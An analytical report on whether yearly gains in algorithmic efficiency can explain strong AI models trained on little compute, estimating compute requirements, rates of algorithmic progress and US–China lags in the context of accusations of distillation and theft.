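# Can algorithmic efficiency explain strong AI models trained on little compute?

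## Why a strong model trained on little compute raises suspicion

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence is the amount of ability that developers get out of a given amount of computation. It rises each year as researchers improve model designs, training data and training methods. The topic drew wide attention at the turn of 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the leading American ones on a much smaller reported budget, and then R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Some observers suspected that the company had taken methods or models from its rivals. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued instead that the cost of training a model of any given quality falls steeply every year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with that trend. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor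 with its own reasons to make DeepSeek's achievement look ordinary, but outsiders can check his claim, at least roughly.

### What training takes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine what it produces. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very long run of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. This is all arithmetic, and a single arithmetic step on non-integer numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run, excluding experiments and failed runs.

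Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs a total of C ≈ 6ND operations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation. By this estimate, Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

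Companies often report chip time instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.8 × 10^18 in an hour, so Chinchilla's training would take about 330,000 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on a thousand such chips. The largest developers now use far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text, at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The same number of GPU-hours can represent different amounts of compute, because a lab with faster chips, or one that keeps its chips busier, performs more operations per hour. Dollar cost is an even less direct measure of compute, because it also depends on the price of chip time.

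A headline about "little compute" may also refer to how many chips a company has, rather than the compute used in one training run. Most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. So a lab can report a small final run and still own many chips.

More compute normally gives a better model, and does so predictably enough that researchers have fitted curves to it, known as scaling laws. The standard measure is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions of the next token, where lower is better. The best-known formula comes from the Chinchilla study, which fitted it to more than 400 models:

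L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the amount of text, and the study's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split in that proportion, lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.86. Small drops in loss like this go with large gains in what a model can do. In Amodei's made-up illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million 40%, and one that costs $100 million 60%.

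Training compute predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Experiments in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) related training FLOP to final benchmark accuracy with a single simple law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the general pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed regularity and could break. Pre-training compute is less closely tied to the performance users see. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training (further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant) and the choice of data among the things that weaken this connection. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal, so the normal amount of compute for a given ability is a range.

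### From a compute gap to an accusation

Training a model to capability K normally takes about C operations. When a lab reports using far fewer, or seems to own too few chips to have performed that many, people suspect that its account leaves something out.

Large gaps in compute between AI developers are common. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported that in some tests it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with far less computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already offered an explanation for such results in April. He argued that Chinese firms were harvesting the answers of American models on an industrial scale, and that this let them release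 products that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three federal agencies made the same argument about DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has instead said that the company could not simply add compute and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected to the accusation, mainly arguing that officials had not justified it.

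The inference establishes only that the account is incomplete. At least six things could complete it:

- The lab found better training methods itself, or read about them in public.
- The lab obtained a leaked method, meaning a training technique from a rival's confidential work.
- The lab stole a rival's weights and built on them, which the analysts behind the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* thought unlikely in DeepSeek's case but had no way to rule out.
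- The lab used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and so benefited from computation that a rival had paid for.
- The lab has hidden chips and used more compute than it admits, as Kratsios alleged when he said that Moonshot had reached banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, a charge reported in The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.
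- The model is weaker than its benchmark scores suggest because the lab trained it to do well on those tests, a complaint about Kimi K3 that appears in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. Hidden chips would mean the compute figure is wrong, and flattering benchmarks would mean the capability figure is wrong. Better methods, leaked methods, stolen weights and distillation are all consistent with both figures being right, but they differ in where the savings came from.

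This report tests whether better methods, developed in-house or learned from public research, can explain strong models trained on little compute. This explanation should come first because it requires no wrongdoing and because every lab's methods are always improving. Accusations of wrongdoing are then relevant only to performance that better methods can't explain.

### Putting a number on ordinary progress

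For this test, an improvement is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Amodei calls this a compute multiplier. With a gain of 2, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP reaches the performance that used to take 10^24 FLOP.

Chinchilla provides an example. Gopher, a 2021 model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. Training it took roughly 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula above gives it a loss of 1.99. A model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens has the same predicted loss for about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Splitting the compute budget better between parameters and tokens therefore gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.4 at that scale. It required no new chips or type of model, and after 2022 any lab could read how to do it.

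The phrase "at that scale" matters because the gain from an improvement can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the performance of the old method with compute C. For some improvements, f is about the same for small and large runs. For scale-dependent improvements, f changes with the size of the run, so a figure measured in a small experiment will be wrong for a big model. Researchers can also estimate a gain from two finished models, using the approach in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They take a smaller model that has the improvement and a larger one that lacks it, check that the two perform about equally, and divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. The models should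 otherwise be as similar as possible, or the ratio will also reflect other differences between them.

Over time, these gains add up to algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms, data or training methods. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes this progress as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute, which means developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

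Three more quantities turn this into a test of a particular model. The compute shortfall is the training compute of a comparison model of equal capability, divided by the training compute of the model in question. The lag is the time between the two releases. The efficiency allowance is the shortfall that measured algorithmic progress would produce over that lag. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after m months it has fallen by

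allowance = r^(m/12)

Dividing the shortfall by the allowance gives the factor that ordinary progress does not explain. Division is correct because gains multiply. For example, two successive twofold improvements make a fourfold improvement.

Suppose Lab A releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and twelve months later Lab B releases an equally capable model and reports using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 a year, a typical lab would by then need about 10^25 FLOP to match Lab A's model. Lab B's reported figure is less than a third of that, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 unexplained.

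The unexplained factor depends heavily on r and m. With a lag of only six months, Lab B's allowance would be 1.7 and the unexplained factor 5.8. With a lag of two years, the allowance would be 9, which would explain almost the whole gap. If efficiency improved by a factor of 10 a year, twelve months would be enough to explain all of it. An analyst could reach either conclusion by choosing r and m to suit, so both have to be set before examining the suspect model.

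"Equal capability" needs the same care. If Lab B's model is somewhat worse, part of the compute gap exists because the other lab trained a better model, and that part has to be removed before the division. Amodei makes this adjustment for DeepSeek-V3, which he estimates is behind the American models by a factor of about 2 in compute.

An unexplained factor is also weaker evidence than it seems, because r describes a trend across many labs and any one lab can be well off it. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At a rate of threefold a year, one month of progress explains a factor of only 1.1, which leaves a factor of more than 4 unexplained between two American companies. An inefficient comparison model can also make a suspect look unusually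 efficient. That may explain part of this gap, since Epoch AI judges that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

The test starts with r, for which published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The second step is to account for the lag and for the fact that the richer lab benefits from much of the same progress. The third is to identify what the measured gains consist of and how much three techniques that DeepSeek used can save: mixture-of-experts, multi-head latent attention and the FP8 number format. The last step is to compare those savings with the actual figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Whatever they leave unexplained can then be weighed against the claims of theft.

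## Choosing a rate for how fast compute requirements fall

Published values for r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, run from less than 2 to about 60. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. Over a lag of twelve months, an r of 60 would explain a compute shortfall twenty times as large as an r of 3 would.

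*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. Some of that spread is noise from thin data. The rest arises because researchers measure different things and call all of them algorithmic progress.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

The more direct method is to fit a line through the models that reached a fixed capability with the least training compute at the time. A researcher picks a level, such as a benchmark score, and starts with the first model that reached it. Each later model that reaches it with less training compute than any earlier one adds another point. On a chart of compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the points slope downwards and the slope gives the rate. A fall of one power of ten a year means r = 10, and a fall of half a power of ten means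 r ≈ 3.2.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of how fast compute requirements fall in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, or a halving roughly every 16 months, the figure used in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). The estimate covers only image classification, so it is only background here and not a candidate for r.

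Statistical estimates start from an equation for how compute, time and performance relate. Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts the loss from parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and added the calendar. In their version every parameter and every token counts for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

These effective amounts replace N and D in the formula, and a fitting program finds the values of a and b that best match the record of real models. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add, so r = e^(a+b). For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

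Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They had the necessary details for 231 and used at most three models from any one paper. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that did best at predicting models left out of the fit. In that version, compute requirements halve every 8.4 months, or r ≈ 2.7, which most people round to 3.

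The uncertainty around that figure differs between versions of the paper. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to rates between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same central estimate but a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or rates between 1.5 and 64. The published interval is wider, even though a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one, because the team recalculated it after updating its data, according to Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, had also found a bug in the code, but fixing it hardly changed the numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study. This range is close to the preprint's and suggests much less uncertainty than the published version does.

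A fitted line may rest on only three or four models, so one odd model can tilt it badly. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 one month later with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. A statistical model uses many more data points, but its accuracy depends on its equation. The equation that Ho and colleagues used falsely assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time.

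### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text is some distance from what people mean by a strong model, so later estimates use benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Anson Ho, puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of a lab's methods. To find k, Ho and co-authors looked inside three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

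This figure is very sensitive to k. Using only the original Llama family gives a factor of 5 a year and using only Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the equation attributes more of the overall improvement to better methods. Ho and co-authors had no explanation for the difference. The intervals across the families run from 1 to 50.

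They also tried several alternatives:

- Including distilled models, which the main estimate leaves out, gives about 5 a year.
- Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 for the most capable models and 3.5 for those with the best methods. These figures are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit credits some of the gain from methods to compute.
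- Fitting lines through the cheapest models gives a median of about 10, but individual capability bands range from 2 to 400.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead estimates the rate from the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, it grew roughly as the 0.454 power of training compute, so a 3.3-fold longer horizon would take about 14 times the compute. Actual training compute grew only about fourfold a year, so better methods have to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5 a year. This estimate includes gains from post-training,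 which the loss-based estimate misses, but the exponent comes from just two model families.

The highest estimates come from fitting lines to recent models. In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's training compute figures for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scher fitted a separate line for each five-point step on the index. On the median line, compute requirements fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to steps with more models was nearly 60-fold, and individual steps ranged from 2-fold to an implausible 30,000-fold. Epoch AI reports Scher's overall judgement as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

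Scher calculates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23. The later model scored higher in its reasoning mode. That is an 11-fold fall in training compute, equivalent to about 47-fold over a year.

Ho reviewed all of this in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter and settled on a best guess of a factor of 10 a year. The guess is meant to cover all training, including post-training, where the evidence is thinnest. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal figure of 3 a year for post-training, without explanation. The first reasoning models gave a gain of roughly a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics tests. If pre-training and post-training each improved by a factor of 3 a year, the combined rate would be 9 a year. As a simple check, Ho notes that OpenAI's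 gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute. The trend in OpenAI's models on that test suggests 2 to 5 a year.

The table gives the estimates as yearly factors. Tadepalli's estimate combines four published figures and mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, so it is a weaker guide to training compute.

| Estimate | What it tracks | r | Interval |
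|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) |
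| Scher | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mostly running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how far better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, as did Scher. Both compared a model that had reached some level of capability with later models that reached it using less compute.

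Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it properly would require training a model with 2020 methods and 2025 compute, and nobody spends that much money on obsolete methods. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate, or rely on an equation such as the one in the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tracks roughly the best score that models achieve at each level of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. Curves fitted to earlier generations still described later releases well on four of the six, and the best score at a given level of compute clearly kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year on all tasks. But progress can be hard to see on benchmarks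 where the best models already score near the maximum, so these results are only weak evidence for a very low rate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures both kinds of progress, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. Methods shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, so they improved roughly 3.5-fold a year. The lowest training compute used to reach a fixed, low score fell much faster. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold in a little over two years, which is at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

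The top-ranked model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and the share of the leader's score that compute accounted for rose from 77% to 88%. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to train good small models, but they did comparatively little to improve the best models.

A lab accused of training a model that is too strong for the compute it used is nearly always a follower. It knows the capability is reachable, which saves it from some dead ends, and it can read published research and use existing models to produce or filter its training data. The catch-up rate is the right standard for judging such labs because it measures how quickly labs in that position have cut the compute needed to match a capability. The frontier rate would make ordinary followers look suspicious.

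The catch-up rate is awkward to use as a test for theft, because some of the low-compute models behind the trend learned from the outputs of larger ones. Scher included these models on purpose, reasoning that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That is sensible for predicting how fast capabilities spread, but it means that the "ordinary" rate may already include some unauthorised distillation, which is what critics allege. The *Rosetta Stone* estimates hardly changed when Ho and co-authors put distilled models back in (5 a year against 6), which is reassuring. But labs often don't disclose distillation, so nobody can sort the models reliably. It therefore makes sense to check whether a low rate can explain a compute shortfall before trying a high one. If only a rate of 20 can explain it, the lab is probably typical of followers, but this is weaker evidence about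 how followers reduce their compute.

Individual models also vary widely around any trend, so it isn't unusual for a single model to beat the trend by a factor of 3 or 4. In the MMLU-Pro data, Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient with its compute as one at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from errors in the compute figures. They estimate that DeepSeek's typical efficiency is 2.3 times that of small developers, and that Microsoft's, the highest they report, is about 60 times that of small developers.

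### Objections to the estimates

Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that statistical estimates of the rate can be biased because labs choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. A lab with excellent methods might stop at a modest amount of data, since it is already ahead. Models with less data then do better than they otherwise would, so the fit underestimates how much extra data helps. It attributes too much of the improvement over time to better methods, and the estimated rate is too high. If instead the labs with the best methods also have the most data, perhaps because both depend on good engineering, the estimated rate is too low.

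Whitfill simulated this effect with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% a year when data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Other evidence hints that the standard estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that it could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a yearly factor of 2.7 to about 1.12, which would leave almost no efficiency allowance.

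Ho accepted that this could be devastating for the paper's estimate. But Whitfill said the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Two later estimates, from the *Rosetta Stone* paper and Whitfill's own work on time horizons, avoid much of the problem because they measure the effect of compute within model families, where the methods are the same. Those estimates are 6 and 3.5, so it would be surprising if the true figure were close to 1.

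In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that three similar, well-known figures among the lower estimates describe different things, so they don't confirm one another. The figures are a halving every 8 months from Ho and colleagues, Amodei's guess of a factor of about 4 a year, and a factor of about 3 a year based on the prices of open models. The price figure is about running models, and Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects the distillation of big models into small ones. Amodei's figure may count some improvements twice, for instance when engineers restore the efficiency that a larger cluster of chips had lost.

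Byrnes objects to the 8-month figure on the grounds that some one-off improvements are worth more at larger scale. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM around 2018, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. If that advantage were ten times as large at 2025 compute levels as at 2018 levels, the trend would show a tenfold gain even if nobody had improved anything in between. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that the usual equation is misspecified because past progress has strongly favoured large training runs. If so, a lab with a small run would get less from the same improvements. The ablation experiments in a later section bear directly on this.

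Ho agrees that scale matters but doubts that it is the full explanation, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The objection also weakens the catch-up lines less, since they show that a later model matched an earlier one with less compute, whatever the cause.

As a sanity check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, against about $43,000 for the original, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to better use of the chips, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and the split is guesswork. Still, it suggests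 that catch-up can be slow, at least for a small project aiming at an old target.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, challenged Scher's much higher numbers. He first suspected two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, of inflating Scher's numbers, because he thought their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted average fell from 57 a year to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method was unreliable because its results ranged from about 1 to many thousands, depending on the level and the choice of data.

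Shah also objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that newer models reason at length when answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. Scher accepted the first two as real limitations. On the third, he replied that a better kind of model counts as progress, but granted that the extra compute can make the comparison unfair. They ended up fairly close, and Shah agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catch-up progress.

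Shah also suggested keeping separate figures for catching up with wasteful models such as Grok 3 and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a good rule for this test, because a trend that starts at inefficient models will overstate how fast compute requirements fall for a lab that matched an efficient one.

### A forecast with a date

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher and Shah each predicted the least training compute a model would need to score 65 a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of nearly 13-fold, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, or a fall of about 63-fold to about 4-fold. He added that the result would probably overstate true catch-up progress, for the reasons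 he had already given.

The deadline has passed, but the forecast is hard to score because Artificial Analysis has rebuilt the index several times since the forecast was made. According to VentureBeat, the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which put more weight on long, multi-step tasks. A change of graders in August raised scores slightly. On 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that models had mastered and added two harder ones. By November the index had reached version 5.0, and Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models lists a separate score for each version.

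Comparing Artificial Analysis scores across versions is misleading. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63, lower than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the old scale eleven months earlier.

The closest thing to a test of the forecast is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that it scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The best models scored 50 or less when version 4.0 was introduced, so this small model has very probably passed the old 65. However, its training compute is unknown. At six operations per parameter per token, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 1.9 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took and well outside Shah's interval.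 Settling the forecast would take either the token count or an even smaller model that reached the same level.

### Allowances for three rates

Rates of 3, 10 and 20 times a year cover most of the plausible range. The cautious choice is 3, which is close to the estimates from text prediction and time horizons. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10, and Scher's figure for catch-up specifically is 20. The average of nearly 60 depends too much on a few extreme steps of the index to use as a standard. At a rate as low as 1.7, compute requirements would fall by a factor of only 1.4 over seven months.

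The table applies the formula from the previous section, allowance = r^(m/12), at lags of 4, 7 and 12 months. The choice of rate matters much less at short lags. At four months, the allowances differ by less than a factor of 2, and even the fastest rate doesn't explain a threefold shortfall.

| Rate (r) | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 10 a year | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
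| 20 a year | 2.7 | 5.7 | 20 |

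## Allowing for the time lag and for gains both sides share

The efficiency allowance depends on the lag, and at a lag of zero it is 1 whatever the yearly rate. Falling compute requirements explain how a follower can match a year-old model with little compute, but not how it can do the same for a model released last week, because the leader's methods have improved as well.

Lab A and Lab B from the earlier example show why. After a year of threefold progress, a typical lab could match Lab A's model with a third of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that Lab A used. But Lab A has the better methods too. If it spends another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a new model, that model will be as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, and Lab B would need the full 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. Both labs have become three times as efficient, so the ratio between their efficiencies is unchanged.

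Let C be a model's training compute and A the efficiency of the methods behind it. Two models are equally capable when C × A is the same for both, which means that

C_leader / C_follower = A_follower / A_leader

The left side is the compute shortfall. If the models came out m months apart, the right side has two parts:

shortfall = r^(m/12) × the follower's own advantage

Any lab gets the efficiency allowance, r^(m/12), by waiting. The follower's own advantage, the test's unexplained factor, consists of gains that the follower has and the leader lacks. When a follower matches a current model using little compute, its own advantage has to account for the whole shortfall in compute.

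### How far behind the followers are

Most published lags are backward-looking, meaning that the analyst takes the follower's best model and works out how long ago the leaders had one as good. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and counted the time since the best American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were 7 months behind on average. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

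Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two figures mostly describe the same labs. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for open models, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025.

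The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The US government has accused Chinese labs of theft, but CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

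The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Claude models that were at most two months old.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to remove the lag. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous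 analyst scaling01, calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although Kimi K3's score on the Epoch index was preliminary and based on a few benchmarks. Kimi K3 is especially good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. The two institutes did not estimate how many months behind this puts it.

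| Source | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models | 4–7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

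Claims from the autumn are harder to use. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, but that is a difference in performance, and we can't convert it into a time lag without knowing how fast scores were rising. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This warning points in the opposite direction from China Daily's claim that the gap is narrowing.

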